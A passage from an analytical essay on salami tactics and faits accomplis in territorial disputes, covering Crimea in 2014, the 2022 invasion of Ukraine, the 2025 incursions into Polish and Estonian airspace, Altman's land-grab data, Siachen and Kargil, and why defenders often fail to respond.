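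Only Turchynov voted for martial law. Maass writes that the government told its forces not to resist, but Turchynov's orders at the end of the meeting did allow soldiers to use their weapons if anyone assaulted their bases. The orders also called for mobilisation and the movement of troops to the east and south. For nearly three weeks, until after the annexation, Russian forces mostly surrounded the bases rather than assaulting them, so the garrisons had little occasion to shoot.

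According to RFE/RL's *Behind Closed Doors*, the council itself released the 37-page transcript in February 2016, when Turchynov was its secretary. The transcript reflects better on him than on anyone else, which is a reason to treat it with some care.

The security service chief also told the meeting that the Americans and Germans had asked Ukraine not to begin active operations. Their intelligence suggested that Putin would use such operations to start a large-scale land invasion (UNIAN, *U.S., Germany asked Ukraine not to start active military operation in 2014*). EUobserver (2016) reports that ministers also warned Turchynov that the West would not help. The intelligence may have been right, but the transcript can't show what Putin would have done if the garrisons had fought.

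The United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, and Crimea mattered far less to it than avoiding a fight between nuclear powers. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but they had not promised to fight for it. President Barack Obama said, "We don't need a war." Robert Gates, George W. Bush's defence secretary, had likewise said in 2008 that the United States had spent 45 years avoiding a military confrontation with Russia and that he saw no reason to change.

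### Sanctions against a challenger that expects them

After the war in Georgia, President George W. Bush flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but Russia suffered almost no punishment. Putin probably expected a harsher response in 2014, because annexing Crimea was a much clearer breach of international law. Maass therefore treats Crimea as a case where the challenger expects punishment and acts anyway.

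Economic sanctions could not drive Russian soldiers out of Crimea, so the seizure was unlikely to be reversed. Putin therefore had to weigh the punishment he expected against what he would gain. Taking Crimea would secure the base at Sevastopol and obstruct Ukraine's path into NATO. His approval rating also rose by about 20 points, to over 80 per cent. He had some influence over the size of the punishment through Russia's ban on European farm products and its ability to threaten Europe's energy supply.

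Estimates of what the sanctions cost Russia vary widely:

- Dmitry Medvedev, the prime minister, put the total at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, according to Maass.
- Anton Siluanov, the finance minister, said in November 2014 that sanctions were costing about $40 billion a year and lower oil prices another $90 billion to $100 billion.
- The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2015 that sanctions and Russia's own countermeasures would initially reduce output by 1 to 1.5 per cent, and by as much as 9 per cent if they lasted. In 2019 it put the drag on growth since 2014 at only about 0.2 percentage points a year.

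The estimates vary partly because the effects of sanctions are difficult to separate from those of the collapse in oil prices. None of them isolates the economic losses from annexing Crimea. The first American and European measures in March 2014 were mostly travel bans and asset freezes on individuals. The United States did not restrict major Russian banks and energy companies until 16 July. The next day a missile fired from separatist-held territory in eastern Ukraine destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, and the EU adopted similar restrictions at the end of the month. Oil still cost about $100 a barrel into August, so Putin could hardly have foreseen in March how much sanctions and falling oil prices together would hurt.

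Sanctions did not make Russia return Crimea or end the war it had stirred up in Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east. They may have discouraged Russia from pushing further there in 2014 and 2015, but the evidence for this is mostly that Russia stopped, and Ukrainian resistance could explain that too. They came too late to deter Putin from seizing Crimea, since he could only guess how severe they would be when he decided to act. To make him leave, they would have had to hurt him more than giving up a popular conquest, and they probably never came close.

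### What the 2022 invasion does to the account

In February 2022, the year after Maass published his article, Putin had an easy next step available. He recognised the two separatist republics in Donbas on the 21st and could have sent troops openly into the land they already held. President Joe Biden had said a month earlier that the allies might argue over how to respond to a "minor incursion", which publicly hinted at where the threshold was. Putin instead launched an invasion from the north, east and south on 24 February, and airborne troops attacked an airport just outside Kyiv.

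Many people blame Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine on the responses to its earlier aggression. They argue that Russia got away with invading Georgia and suffered bearable consequences for seizing Crimea, and that Germany even went on to back a second Baltic gas pipeline from Russia, so Putin expected the allies to complain and adjust again. This is plausible, and Hitler told his commanders something similar about the men he had met at Munich. But nobody outside the Kremlin has comparable records for Putin. He also didn't need to infer the American response from 2014, because Biden said in December 2021 that sending American troops to defend Ukraine was not on the table.

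The other view is that Putin gave up small steps because they had failed. He wanted influence over the government in Kyiv, and taking land had made that harder to get. Crimea and the occupied parts of Donbas had been home to many of Ukraine's most pro-Russian voters, who no longer took part in its elections. The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 would have returned the Donbas territories to Ukraine with a special status that might have given Moscow a say in the country's affairs, but the two sides never agreed on how to carry them out. Ukraine signed a trade and political agreement with the EU, wrote the aim of joining NATO into its constitution in 2019, and rebuilt its army.

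I think the second view better explains why Putin changed his method. A government that only wanted more land at little risk would have taken the easy step in Donbas. Putin sent troops to Kyiv and publicly urged the Ukrainian army to seize power, which is strong evidence that he wanted to replace Ukraine's government. The two views are compatible, since the first helps explain why he thought the risk was acceptable, but that part is inference.

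The invasion also shows a limit of Fearon's model, in which each piece of land makes the challenger stronger. Crimea gave Russia a base from which to overrun much of southern Ukraine in 2022, but each gain also turned Ukrainians in the rest of the country against Russia and gave them a reason to arm. Teniukh had expected Russian troops to get from the Chernihiv region to Kyiv in a day. In 2022 they spent about five weeks trying to take Kyiv and the city of Chernihiv, then withdrew without taking either. Whatever accepting the loss of Crimea may have taught Putin, it gave Ukraine eight years to prepare.

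Western governments then froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves and imposed far heavier sanctions than in 2014. Three years later Russia still occupied about a fifth of Ukraine.

### Drones over Poland and fighters over Estonia

During the night of 9–10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace while Russia was attacking Ukraine. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down several, the first time since the invasion began that NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Many of the drones were cheap decoys made largely of foam and plywood. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said that electronic jamming had sent some drones off course. President Donald Trump suggested that the incursion could have been a mistake, but the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not.

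Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can request when it feels threatened. Article 5, the pledge of mutual defence, applies only if there is an armed attack. On 12 September NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that added allied aircraft and air defences along its eastern edge. The next day a drone spent about 50 minutes in Romanian airspace while Romanian fighters followed it without shooting.

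On 19 September three Russian MiG-31 fighters flew into Estonian airspace near the small island of Vaindloo and stayed for about twelve minutes. Estonia said they had no flight plans, had switched off their transponders and were not in radio contact with its controllers. Italian F-35s intercepted them. Russia said the jets had kept to neutral waters on their way to Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic coast. Estonia also called for Article 4 consultations, and on 23 September the allies warned that they would use all necessary military and non-military means to defend themselves.

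Poland and Estonia had strong reasons to think that the incursions were deliberate. Drones had strayed into Poland before, but never so many in one night, and the three fighters stayed in Estonian airspace for twelve minutes, a long time for a navigational error. Neither fact proves that the Kremlin ordered a test of NATO, since jamming can send drones off course and the route down the Gulf of Finland passes close to Estonian airspace.

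These flights were closer to Schelling's probes. They weren't yet salami tactics by Maass's definition, because the aircraft left and Russia held nothing afterwards that NATO had to accept or reverse. If the flights were deliberate, Russia could use them to learn how quickly the allies react and to get them used to seeing Russian aircraft overhead. NATO still had the advantage of deterrence, since Russia would have to send the next aircraft, but NATO had to decide what it would shoot at. A pilot can destroy an unmanned decoy without killing anyone, but shooting down a MiG would probably kill its crew.

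The allies left that threshold vague. On the day of the Estonian consultations, Trump said that NATO countries should shoot down Russian aircraft that entered their airspace. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said commanders would decide based on the threat each aircraft posed. A month later, two Russian military aircraft flew about 700 metres into Lithuania and left after 18 seconds.

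## How often small seizures succeed, and how the Kargil seizure failed

Florida, Berlin, the Spratlys and Crimea are famous because they had large consequences, so they are a poor guide to how often small seizures succeed. A fair estimate also needs the forgotten cases, such as disputes between two governments over villages and sandbanks that hardly anyone else noticed. Dan Altman has compiled a list of these cases.

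### Counting land grabs

*By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (Altman 2017) uses new data on every "land grab" since 1918 to compare faits accomplis with coercion and with brute force, in which a state defeats its opponent and dictates terms. For Altman, a fait accompli differs from brute force because the state making a limited gain bets that its opponent won't escalate to undo it.

Altman applies these categories largely by size. He treats attempts to conquer entire states as brute force and attempts to take small parts of them as faits accomplis. Land that a government cedes under threat counts as coercion. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is therefore brute force, the cession of the Sudetenland is coercion, and the seizure of Crimea is a fait accompli. This makes cases easier to code, because what a state tried to take is usually much clearer than how its leaders expected the other side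 to react.

| Period | Land grabs | Cessions after a publicly declared threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1918–1944 | 30 | 11 |
| 1945–2016 | 82 | 2 |
| Total | 112 | 13 |

(The first row is the total minus the second.)

States gained territory by fait accompli nearly nine times as often as by threat. Most of that gap opened after 1945. States gained land by threat fairly often between the wars but have hardly ever done so since.

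The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) points out that only 84 of the 112 land grabs were distinct cases. The other 28 were immediate attempts by the victim to retake the ground, which Altman counts as separate land grabs. Without them, the ratio of land grabs to cessions is about six and a half to one. The ratio also compares gains, not success rates. The thirteen cessions could have come from twenty public threats or from two hundred, and the count would miss any government that gave up land after a private warning. Every gain also counts equally, whether it is the Sudetenland or an empty islet.

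Defenders immediately tried to retake the ground after 28 of the 84 seizures, or a third, which gives a rough idea of how often they refused to accept a step. The share that challengers kept for good may differ from the remaining two thirds, because some attempts at recovery fail and some defenders get land back years later by fighting or bargaining.

Altman also found that "most land grabs do not start wars". War was especially rare when the land was an island. By December 2018 Altman had counted 36 island seizures since 1918, or 28 without the repeats, and only Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 had led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of these seizures. That is discouraging for a country like the Philippines that relies on an ally, although probably few of the victims had a treaty with a power as strong as the United States.

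Altman's 2026 book *Taking Territory* covers 175 conquest attempts from 1918 to 2024. Because these are attempts, the number can't be compared directly with the 112 seizures. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book shows that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945. This is compatible with most land grabs not leading to war, because wars between states are rare. If states seized small places a hundred times and ten of the seizures led to war, each challenger would have had good odds of avoiding war, but those ten wars might be a large share of all the wars in the period.

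The danger extends to countries with nuclear weapons. Altman's slides list two occasions when nuclear powers have fought each other, both over small pieces of ground. China and the Soviet Union fought over Zhenbao, a river island on their border, in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought over the heights near Kargil in 1999.

### From whole countries to empty places

Conquest appears to have almost ended after 1945 if only successful conquests are counted. The Territorial Change Data lists 210 conquests and annexations between 1816 and 1945, or 1.6 a year, and only 26 since then, or about 0.4 a year. Many scholars attributed this decline to a territorial integrity norm, the idea that states should not use force to move borders.

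In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman argues that this history leaves out too much, so he counts failed attempts as well as successful ones and includes much smaller places. Attempts to conquer entire states became rare, but attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common than earlier research had recognised. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then set out to occupy large territories, whereas now they more often seize a small area first and then try to avoid war.

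Challengers have also increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where a seizure is less likely to start a war. The Economist found in the same data that violent bids for territory fell from roughly one a year to almost none if small islands and unpopulated areas are left out. Whether conquest has declined therefore depends heavily on whether these places are counted.

Altman concludes that the risk of war restrains states much more than the norm against taking territory does. He reasons that if the norm were the main restraint, seizures of small, empty places should have declined along with large seizures, and they didn't. This is a strong argument against a norm that covers every border equally, but a weaker one against a norm with a threshold, like the commitments Schelling described. Governments might sincerely condemn conquest and still find an uninhabited islet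 too trivial to act on, which would produce much the same data.

Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, used this research to criticise American military planning. He argued that seizures cluster around long-running disputes over neighbouring land, particularly where the border is poorly defined or its legal status is in question. Planners were preparing for Russia to overrun all three Baltic states, but an attempt to seize one border town would fit the historical record better. He also doubted that challengers study the military balance as closely as planners do. Pakistan was weaker than India when it moved into the heights above Kargil, and Argentina attacked the Falklands because its leaders thought Britain would not fight.

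Fifteen months after Kofman's article, Russia tried to take Kyiv. Ukraine was not an American ally, so the invasion doesn't refute his claim about the Baltic states, but it shows that an event that is rare in a dataset can still happen soon.

### Officers who act without orders

Many of the places in Altman's data seem barely worth seizing. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material value of disputed land and the ethnic ties of its inhabitants explain little about why states have seized it since 1945. They propose instead that "actors more often seize territory to be seen seizing it". Military officers take small pieces of disputed land to win promotion or political office, especially in countries where the army is politically powerful.

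If they are right, Maass's inequality for the challenger can fail because it treats the challenger as one person, when the officer gets the promotion and the country suffers most of the punishment, u. A general may therefore gain from ordering a seizure that is bad for the state, and a defender who threatens the state with sanctions may be threatening someone who did not make the decision.

In *Inadvertent Expansion*, Nicholas Anderson examines territorial expansion by the great powers since 1816 and finds that nearly one case in four began without authority from the capital. Officers, colonial adventurers or other agents on the edge of a state or empire took the land and presented their own leaders with a fait accompli. This happened significantly more often in places with no connection to the global telegraph network, where the capital could not monitor its agents. Anderson's last great-power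 case is Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931, which the Japanese army in the region launched on its own.

Leaders then had to choose whether to keep land they had not asked for. Anderson finds three pressures to keep it. Their agents had already spent the effort and resources needed to take it, politicians and the public rallied behind them, and giving it back would now look humiliating. Leaders mostly gave it up when they expected serious trouble from another power. Russia returned the Ili region to China in 1881, after occupying it for nearly ten years, because it feared a war. France returned Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, after an officer seized it in 1873. When another officer seized it a decade later, France kept it, having underestimated the risk of war with China.

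Florida is also one of Anderson's cases. He thinks Andrew Jackson did act independently in 1818, which would make Monroe's excuse to Spain partly true. This complicates Schelling's account of the probe, in which a government blames a local commander for something it wanted. The defender hears the same excuse whether or not it is true, but it may not need to know. In either case the government has to decide whether to keep the gain, and a credible risk of war, which Spain could not create, can affect that decision.

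Modern communications have not stopped soldiers in smaller states from seizing territory without orders. Anderson cites Altman and Lee's data, in which soldiers may have acted without orders from their civilian superiors in roughly one in five conquest attempts since 1950. In 1983, for example, Nigerian forces under General Muhammadu Buhari seized several islands in Lake Chad against the president's orders. Anderson also reports the view that Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, had no authorisation from Moscow when he crossed into Donbas with 52 volunteers in April 2014 and set off the war there. Girkin claimed the credit, but he had an obvious interest in doing so.

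### What a list of seizures leaves out

Altman's list omits seizures that governments considered but abandoned. If challengers move only where they expect to get away with it, most of their attempts will succeed, even if deterrence works well everywhere else. A high success rate may therefore show mainly that challengers choose their targets carefully. The finding that they now prefer places without garrisons also suggests careful choice, but it can't show how many seizures a garrison would have prevented.

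Under Altman's definitions, the list of 112 land grabs would also exclude much of what earlier sections described. The Rhineland was already German, Austria was an entire state, and the taking of the Sudetenland counts as coercion. Hitler's steps before the war would therefore add almost nothing to the list, although they are the example people most often use to warn against small concessions. China enlarged reefs it already occupied, and it took control of Scarborough Shoal with ships, without landing anyone. The Soviets closed roads to Berlin without moving the border.

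The data also list each seizure separately, without recording whether it was part of a series. Under Maass's definition, a seizure counts as a salami tactic only if the challenger has further gains in view. Two seizures by the same state from the same neighbour might be steps in one policy or separate quarrels over different villages ten years apart. The data are therefore good evidence that defenders often accept a small loss, but much weaker evidence of how often one loss leads to another.

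### Siachen, 1984

India and Pakistan have divided Kashmir between them since their first war over it in 1947–48. After another war in 1971 they agreed on a boundary called the Line of Control, but they marked it on the map only as far as a point known as NJ9842. Under a 1949 agreement, the line continued "thence north to the glaciers", which was too vague to fix its route. Nobody lived beyond that point, and neither army kept troops there.

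Both governments saw an opportunity in the gap. In the 1970s and early 1980s Pakistan gave foreign mountaineers permission to climb around the Siachen Glacier, and some foreign maps began to show the area as Pakistani. India sent military mountaineers. In April 1984, believing that Pakistan was about to occupy the area, India flew soldiers to the passes on the Saltoro Ridge, which overlooks the glacier from the west. When Pakistani troops arrived, the Indians already held the high ground. The Pakistanis attacked several times over the following years but failed to dislodge them. Cold, altitude and avalanches killed more men on both sides than the fighting did.

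Siachen met nearly all the conditions that favour a fait accompli in Altman's data and Maass's model. The ground was empty, the existing agreement did not cover it, and whoever got there first was very hard to remove. Pakistan never accepted the loss, but it could not reverse it without greater sacrifices than it was willing to make. Its officers remembered that India had taken ground by surprise and kept it without a general war.

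### The empty posts above Kargil

The town of Kargil lies on the Indian side of the Line of Control, on the road from Srinagar to Leh. That road was the main supply route for Ladakh and for the Indian troops at Siachen. Both armies held posts in the nearby mountains, some above 5,000 metres, and usually left many of them empty in winter.

In the winter of 1998–99, soldiers of Pakistan's Northern Light Infantry, recruited in the mountains on the Pakistani side, crossed the Line of Control and occupied the heights near Kargil, including posts that Indian troops had left for the season. They advanced several kilometres along a front well over 100 kilometres long. Observers on some of the peaks could direct artillery fire onto the Srinagar–Leh road. Pakistan said the men were Kashmiri militants it did not control.

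General Pervez Musharraf, who became army chief in October 1998, planned the operation with a handful of other generals. In February 1999, while the troops were moving in, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif held peace talks in Lahore with his Indian counterpart, Atal Bihari Vajpayee. Sharif later said the generals had kept him in the dark, but Musharraf insisted they had briefed him. If Sharif was telling the truth, Kargil was one of the seizures that officers began without proper civilian approval. Even then, career ambition would not necessarily explain Musharraf's decision, since he already held the army's top post.

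Pakistan has never published an official inquiry, so we know the planners' reasoning only from participants' later accounts, which are often self-serving. These accounts broadly agree that the generals expected the disguise to let Pakistan deny responsibility. They also expected that Indian infantry would struggle to climb steep, bare slopes under fire, and that winter would return before they got far. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, so the generals believed India would not dare widen the war by attacking across the line or the international border. They thought foreign governments, alarmed by a fight between two nuclear powers, would press for a ceasefire that left the troops where they were. Pakistan might then trade the heights for Siachen, or at least bring the Kashmir dispute back to international attention.

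### India fights on its own side of the line

Indian patrols found the intruders in early May, after shepherds reported strangers on the ridges. The army at first thought they were a small group of militants, and several patrols took heavy casualties before it understood how many positions it had lost. On 26 May India began air strikes, the first against targets in Kashmir since 1971.

Vajpayee's government ordered the army and air force to stay on the Indian side of the Line of Control. This rule added heavily to the army's casualties, because attacking the supply routes behind the Pakistani posts would have been much easier than climbing towards machine guns. Pilots had to fly awkward approaches to avoid crossing the line. The air force lost two jets on one day and a helicopter the next. Eventually the army massed artillery against one height at a time and sent infantry up at night. In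 mid-June it retook Tololing, which overlooks the road near the town of Dras, and on 4 July it retook the summit of Tiger Hill.

The restriction made it easy for outsiders to take India's side, because India was recovering ground behind a line that Pakistan had agreed to and threatening nothing beyond it. In June, India released recordings of telephone calls between Musharraf and his chief of staff, which made it very hard for Pakistan to keep claiming that the fighters were independent militants. The G8 group of leading industrial countries called for the Line of Control to be restored, and China, Pakistan's closest partner, declined to back the operation.

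On 4 July Sharif flew to Washington, where President Bill Clinton refused to link a withdrawal to a settlement of the Kashmir dispute. Sharif agreed to take steps to restore the Line of Control. The Pakistani troops pulled back over the following weeks, although fighting continued at some posts, and India declared the operation over on 26 July. India says 527 of its soldiers died. Pakistan's losses are still disputed.

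### Which assumption failed

The nuclear assumption mostly held. India moved forces towards the border and kept open the option of a wider war, but never crossed the Line of Control. The planners wrongly thought India could only accept the loss or start a much bigger war. India instead fought hard inside a small area. In Maass's terms, the planners expected r, the cost of retaliating, to be prohibitive because they thought any serious retaliation would carry a nuclear risk. India lowered that risk by staying on its side of the line, and accepted more casualties in return.

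They also misjudged how much India thought it was losing. The peaks had little value in themselves, but Indian leaders feared for the road below them and the troops who depended on it. The number of captured posts made the operation look much bigger than a border incident. Vajpayee had visited Lahore three months before and had lost a confidence vote by one vote in April. He was about to fight an election with the war on television every evening, so he could hardly have told voters that the ridges didn't matter.

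Siachen was therefore a misleading precedent for Kargil. In 1984 India moved into an area beyond the end of the agreed line, so Pakistan could complain only that India had taken land both sides claimed. In 1999 Pakistan crossed a stretch of the line that both governments had marked on maps. In both cases the ground was empty and the altitude made a small force hard to remove, but India was still committed to holding the ground above Kargil and had only left its posts there unguarded for the winter.

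The disguise would have been useful to Pakistan if India had not fought back, but it made things worse once the fighting began. Because the government denied having soldiers on the mountains, it could not send its air force to protect them and was slow to accept their bodies. It also could not easily argue for keeping the positions at a ceasefire, since it claimed not to hold them.

How much Indian soldiers and American pressure each contributed to the result is still disputed. Musharraf maintained that his troops were in a strong position and that Sharif squandered it in Washington. The troops did still hold several heights in early July, but India had taken Tololing three weeks before Sharif's flight and was taking Tiger Hill as he arrived. No foreign government was offering the ceasefire in place that the plan needed. Outsiders did intervene, as the planners had expected, but on India's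 side. They would probably have done so less readily if Indian troops had been advancing into Pakistan.

Pakistan later gave its highest medal for bravery to two soldiers who died at Kargil, Karnal Sher Khan and Lalak Jan. India has since kept troops at many of the posts above the road through the winter.

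## Why defenders fail to respond, and what has stopped the next step

India's counterattack at Kargil was unusual. More often, the defender did little beyond protesting, and the challenger kept most of what it had taken. The table compares eleven cases. It lists the harm the defender expected from responding, except for Kargil, where it lists the harm India suffered.

| Case | Size of step | Stated justification | Who would have had to use force first | Cost of stopping or reversing it | What the defender knew of the aim | Response and outcome |
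|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1810–19 | A fort or district at a time | Local revolts, self-defence | Spain | Possible loss of its American empire | The United States wanted all of Florida | Protest and bargaining; Spain ceded it |
| Rhineland, 1936 | About 20,000 troops on German soil | Equality, the Franco-Soviet treaty | France | Full mobilisation | Unsure | Protest; Germany stayed |
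| Sudetenland, 1938 | A borderland of three million German speakers | Self-determination | Germany | A European war | Unsure; Hitler called it his last demand | Concession; Germany took Prague in 1939 |
| Berlin blockade, 1948–49 | Roads, railways and canals closed | "Technical difficulties" | The West on the ground, the Soviets in the air | War for a convoy, money and accidents for an airlift | To change Western policy or push the West out | Airlift; the Soviets lifted the blockade |
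| Berlin Wall, 1961 | A boundary closed from the eastern side | Protection from Western subversion | The West | Entering the eastern sector | To stop people leaving | Protest and 1,500 troops; the Wall stayed, as did the West |
| Scarborough Shoal, 2012 | A few ships that stayed | Chinese territory | The Philippines | Pushing past Chinese ships | Unclear | Withdrawal; China took control |
| Spratly Islands, 2013–16 | Four small reefs, then three large bases | Own territory, living conditions | The Philippines or the United States | A clash with a naval escort | Officials expected a large base by June 2014 | Protests and late patrols; China finished the bases |
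| Second Thomas Shoal, since 2014 | Supply boats stopped or questioned | Illegal grounding | China at the ship, the Philippines farther out | A collision at sea | To remove the ship | Continued supply trips; the Philippines holds the reef but has less control of the route |
| Georgian boundary, since 2013 | From metres of wire to about a kilometre | Marking a state border | Georgia | War with Russia | A border, perhaps more land | Monitoring and protest; the fences stayed |
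| Crimea, 2014 | A peninsula, one building or base at a time | Local self-defence, a referendum | Ukraine | Its best troops, perhaps Kyiv | Leaders feared a wider invasion | Little resistance, then sanctions; Russia annexed it |
| Kargil, 1999 | Empty posts along more than 100 km | Kashmiri militants | India | 527 Indian dead | Unclear at first, then a threat to the road | Attacks on India's side of the line; Pakistan withdrew |

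In seven of the eleven cases, the defender would have had to use force first and the challenger kept its gain. India also had to use force first, but it attacked and won. Germany would have had to invade to take the Sudetenland, but Britain and France gave way. So having to use force first makes a defender less likely to respond but doesn't rule it out. Most of these cases are famous, so the count doesn't show how often defenders generally give in.

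### Six explanations for doing nothing

The burdens and risks of responding explain more of these cases than anything else. Georgia could not fight Russia over an orchard, and Spain could not risk its empire over a fort. This explanation can become circular, because anyone can say afterwards that a defender who did nothing must have found them too great. The Rhineland and Crimea are better evidence because records survive of what advisers told ministers at the time. Gamelin said France would need full mobilisation, and Teniukh expected to lose any troops he sent to Crimea.

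India fought back at Kargil because it was defending the road below the peaks and found a way to fight that limited the risk of a wider war. The risk of responding therefore depends partly on which responses a government has prepared. France had prepared no response between a protest and a mobilisation. Jackson (2016) makes a similar criticism of the United States in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, arguing that if violence is its only response, it must either keep risking war over minor stakes or show restraint each time.

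Disagreement among allies can also prevent a response. Britain would not support a fight for the Rhineland, ASEAN could not agree on China's dredging in the South China Sea, and the Americans and Germans asked Ukraine not to begin operations in Crimea in 2014. India, which fought back at Kargil, needed nobody's consent. But allied disagreement does not explain why Georgia has accepted the fences around South Ossetia, and three Western governments held West Berlin despite their doubts.

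An alliance's decision rule can also make it less likely to respond. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø 2026) models a coalition that jointly owns its deterrent and must vote on whether to retaliate. A rule that makes retaliation easier makes the threat more credible but increases the risk of escalating over a false alarm. As an invented example, suppose each of four members recognises a real attack 70 per cent of the time, mistakes an accident for an attack 10 per cent of the time, and judges independently. If one vote is enough, the coalition retaliates against 99 per cent of attacks and 34 per cent of accidents. If all four must agree, it almost never retaliates by mistake, but it answers only 24 per cent of attacks. Under that unanimity rule, a deniable step that each member has a 50 per cent chance of recognising would go unanswered 94 per cent of the time. NATO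 decides by consensus, though its members can also act alone.

A defender may also fail to respond because it does not value what is being taken. This explains inaction by distant allies much better than inaction by victims. The United States took no position on who owned the Spratly reefs, and many people in Britain thought Germany had a right to garrison the Rhineland, but Spain, Ukraine and the Philippines all wanted what they lost. When a victim cannot respond without help, its ally's indifference may be enough for the seizure to succeed.

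Ambiguity mainly delays a response. India lost several patrols before it understood what had happened above Kargil, and the huts on Mischief Reef could have been fishermen's shelters. Maass (2025), in *Legal Deterrence by Denial*, adds that unclear facts can make a government's agencies argue over which of them should react. But defenders have also failed to respond when the facts were clear. Germany entered the Rhineland openly, and by late 2014 China's dredgers in the Spratly Islands were visible in public satellite pictures. Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2022), in *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?*, suggest that the disguises in Crimea did less to hide the Russians than to give Western leaders "a pretext for inaction". That seems right, since a thin disguise is useful against a government that would rather not act but did not help Pakistan once India had decided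 to fight.

Uncertainty about the challenger's aim helps explain Britain's failure to respond in the 1930s, but it doesn't explain most of the other cases well. British policy hardened as ministers stopped believing that Hitler's aims were limited. Spain, by contrast, knew that the Americans wanted Florida, and Philippine officials expected a large base months before the dredgers reached Fiery Cross. Leaders in Kyiv held back partly because they feared Putin wanted more.

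The weakest of the six explanations is that each accepted step becomes the new normal. It cannot explain why a defender accepts the first step. Later steps are hard to interpret because, as in the ten-step example, a defender with less left to save has less reason to fight, even if it has never got used to its losses. *Salami Tactics* also notes an opposing tendency, which is that people are slow to adjust their reference point after a loss and may take risks to recover what they lost. Pakistani officers still resented the loss of Siachen fifteen years later. The new normal is easier to see in procedures than in feelings. For example, Philippine crews at Second Thomas now answer questions, and China can cite this as a precedent for the next trip.

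### Why a finished step is so hard to reverse

Defenders have been better at stopping a challenger's next step than at forcing it to reverse the last one. In *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交* ("Compellence and coercive diplomacy as responses to faits accomplis"), Onishi (大西, 2023) examined 104 military threats made between 1946 and 2001 and found ten in which a state demanded that another undo a fait accompli. Only one of the ten succeeded, the American demand over Cuba in 1962, compared with about one in three threats in the full set. Even in that case, the United States promised in return not to invade Cuba and agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey.

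Nine of the ten cases led to fighting, and in six of those nine, force later restored the earlier position. The ten include large operations such as Iraq's conquest of Kuwait, so they are not a sample of small steps, and they exclude cases in which the defender made no military threat.

Onishi argues that a state attempts a fait accompli because it already believes that its opponent will not fight, or that it can cope if the opponent does. Later threats seldom change its mind. In 1982 American officials repeatedly told Argentina that Britain was preparing to retake the Falklands, but the Argentine leaders did not believe it. Several challengers also counted on an ally to restrain the defender. After occupying the Buraimi oasis in 1952, Saudi Arabia asked the United States to hold Britain back. The Americans persuaded Britain to accept a standstill, but Britain retook the oasis by force in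 1955.

*Competing in the Gray Zone* (Pettyjohn and Wasser, 2020) applies the same distinction to Russia's everyday pressure on NATO countries, such as disinformation. Because Russia is already applying this pressure, NATO would have to compel it to stop, and threats to retaliate against non-violent acts are hard to believe. NATO can still deter more serious aggression.

In January 2017 Rex Tillerson, the incoming American secretary of state, said that China must stop building islands and would not be allowed access to those it had built. Altman quotes this as an example of relying too much on coercion. China already had people and runways on the islands, and the United States never tried to block its access.

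### What has stopped the next step

Denial, which prevents a step from succeeding, has the best record. The Berlin airlift made the blockade pointless, and since 1999 India has kept soldiers through the winter at many of the posts Pakistan had found empty. Denial works when the defender can arrive before the challenger has finished, or can make the step useless without attacking anyone. The defender must keep up these measures even when nothing happens. *Salami Tactics* recommends watching likely targets closely and fortifying key points so that a seizure takes longer to secure, but notes that challengers pick places their opponents may not think worth the investment.

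In a later article, Maass extends denial to law by proposing that states define aggression short of war, make its usual methods crimes, and share intelligence and policing across borders. This could help against saboteurs or smugglers, whom police can arrest, but it would do little against a dredger working beside its own country's naval base.

Placing people where the challenger must attack them to advance has worked when they occupied exactly the ground it wanted and could not easily leave. The Sierra Madre fits this description, as did the garrison in West Berlin, though the Soviets may never have planned to invade. Survey experiments suggest that soldiers' deaths move public opinion only modestly, so the physical obstacle probably matters more than the threat of retaliation. But the challenger can target the supply route instead. Altman warns that deploying troops can itself be a provocation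 and a fait accompli. He still considers the lack of Japanese troops on the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, a serious weakness. He also warns that China could seize outposts in the Spratlys after their garrisons had left because of a storm.

A clear line helps most when the forbidden act has not begun and would be visible to everyone. The American warning against building on Scarborough Shoal met both conditions and may have worked, though Duterte's friendlier policy could also explain why China has not built there. At Kargil, India gained foreign support because both governments had marked the boundary on maps. But a challenger can also infer from a clear line what it is free to do. Kennedy's three essentials for Berlin did not rule out the Wall, and China has greatly increased its patrols at Scarborough without building there. A pledge can also be clear without being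 believed, as Britain's was over Poland.

Punishing a challenger outside the territory it seized worked against France in the Aosta Valley in 1945, when the French army depended on American supplies and could comply simply by leaving. Russia in 2014 depended less on the West, and it wanted Crimea more than France had wanted the valley. Such punishment works best when the defender controls something the challenger needs soon and says beforehand that it will withhold it. It usually hurts the defender too, and it can bring countermeasures such as Russia's ban on European food.

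A defender can respond with an equivalent step only if it has something comparable to take or withhold. In 1948 the Western powers stopped deliveries to the Soviet zone, which gave the Soviets a reason to settle. Altman suggests that if China seized only the largest of the Senkakus, Japan could occupy the smaller ones instead of attacking or just protesting. Vietnam has matched much of China's building in the Spratlys. This strengthened Vietnam's position, but it did not make China give anything up or stop dredging Antelope Reef. Reciprocal steps also weaken the defender's complaint about the original one. They suit some countries better than others, and the United States, for example, has little use for extra reefs.

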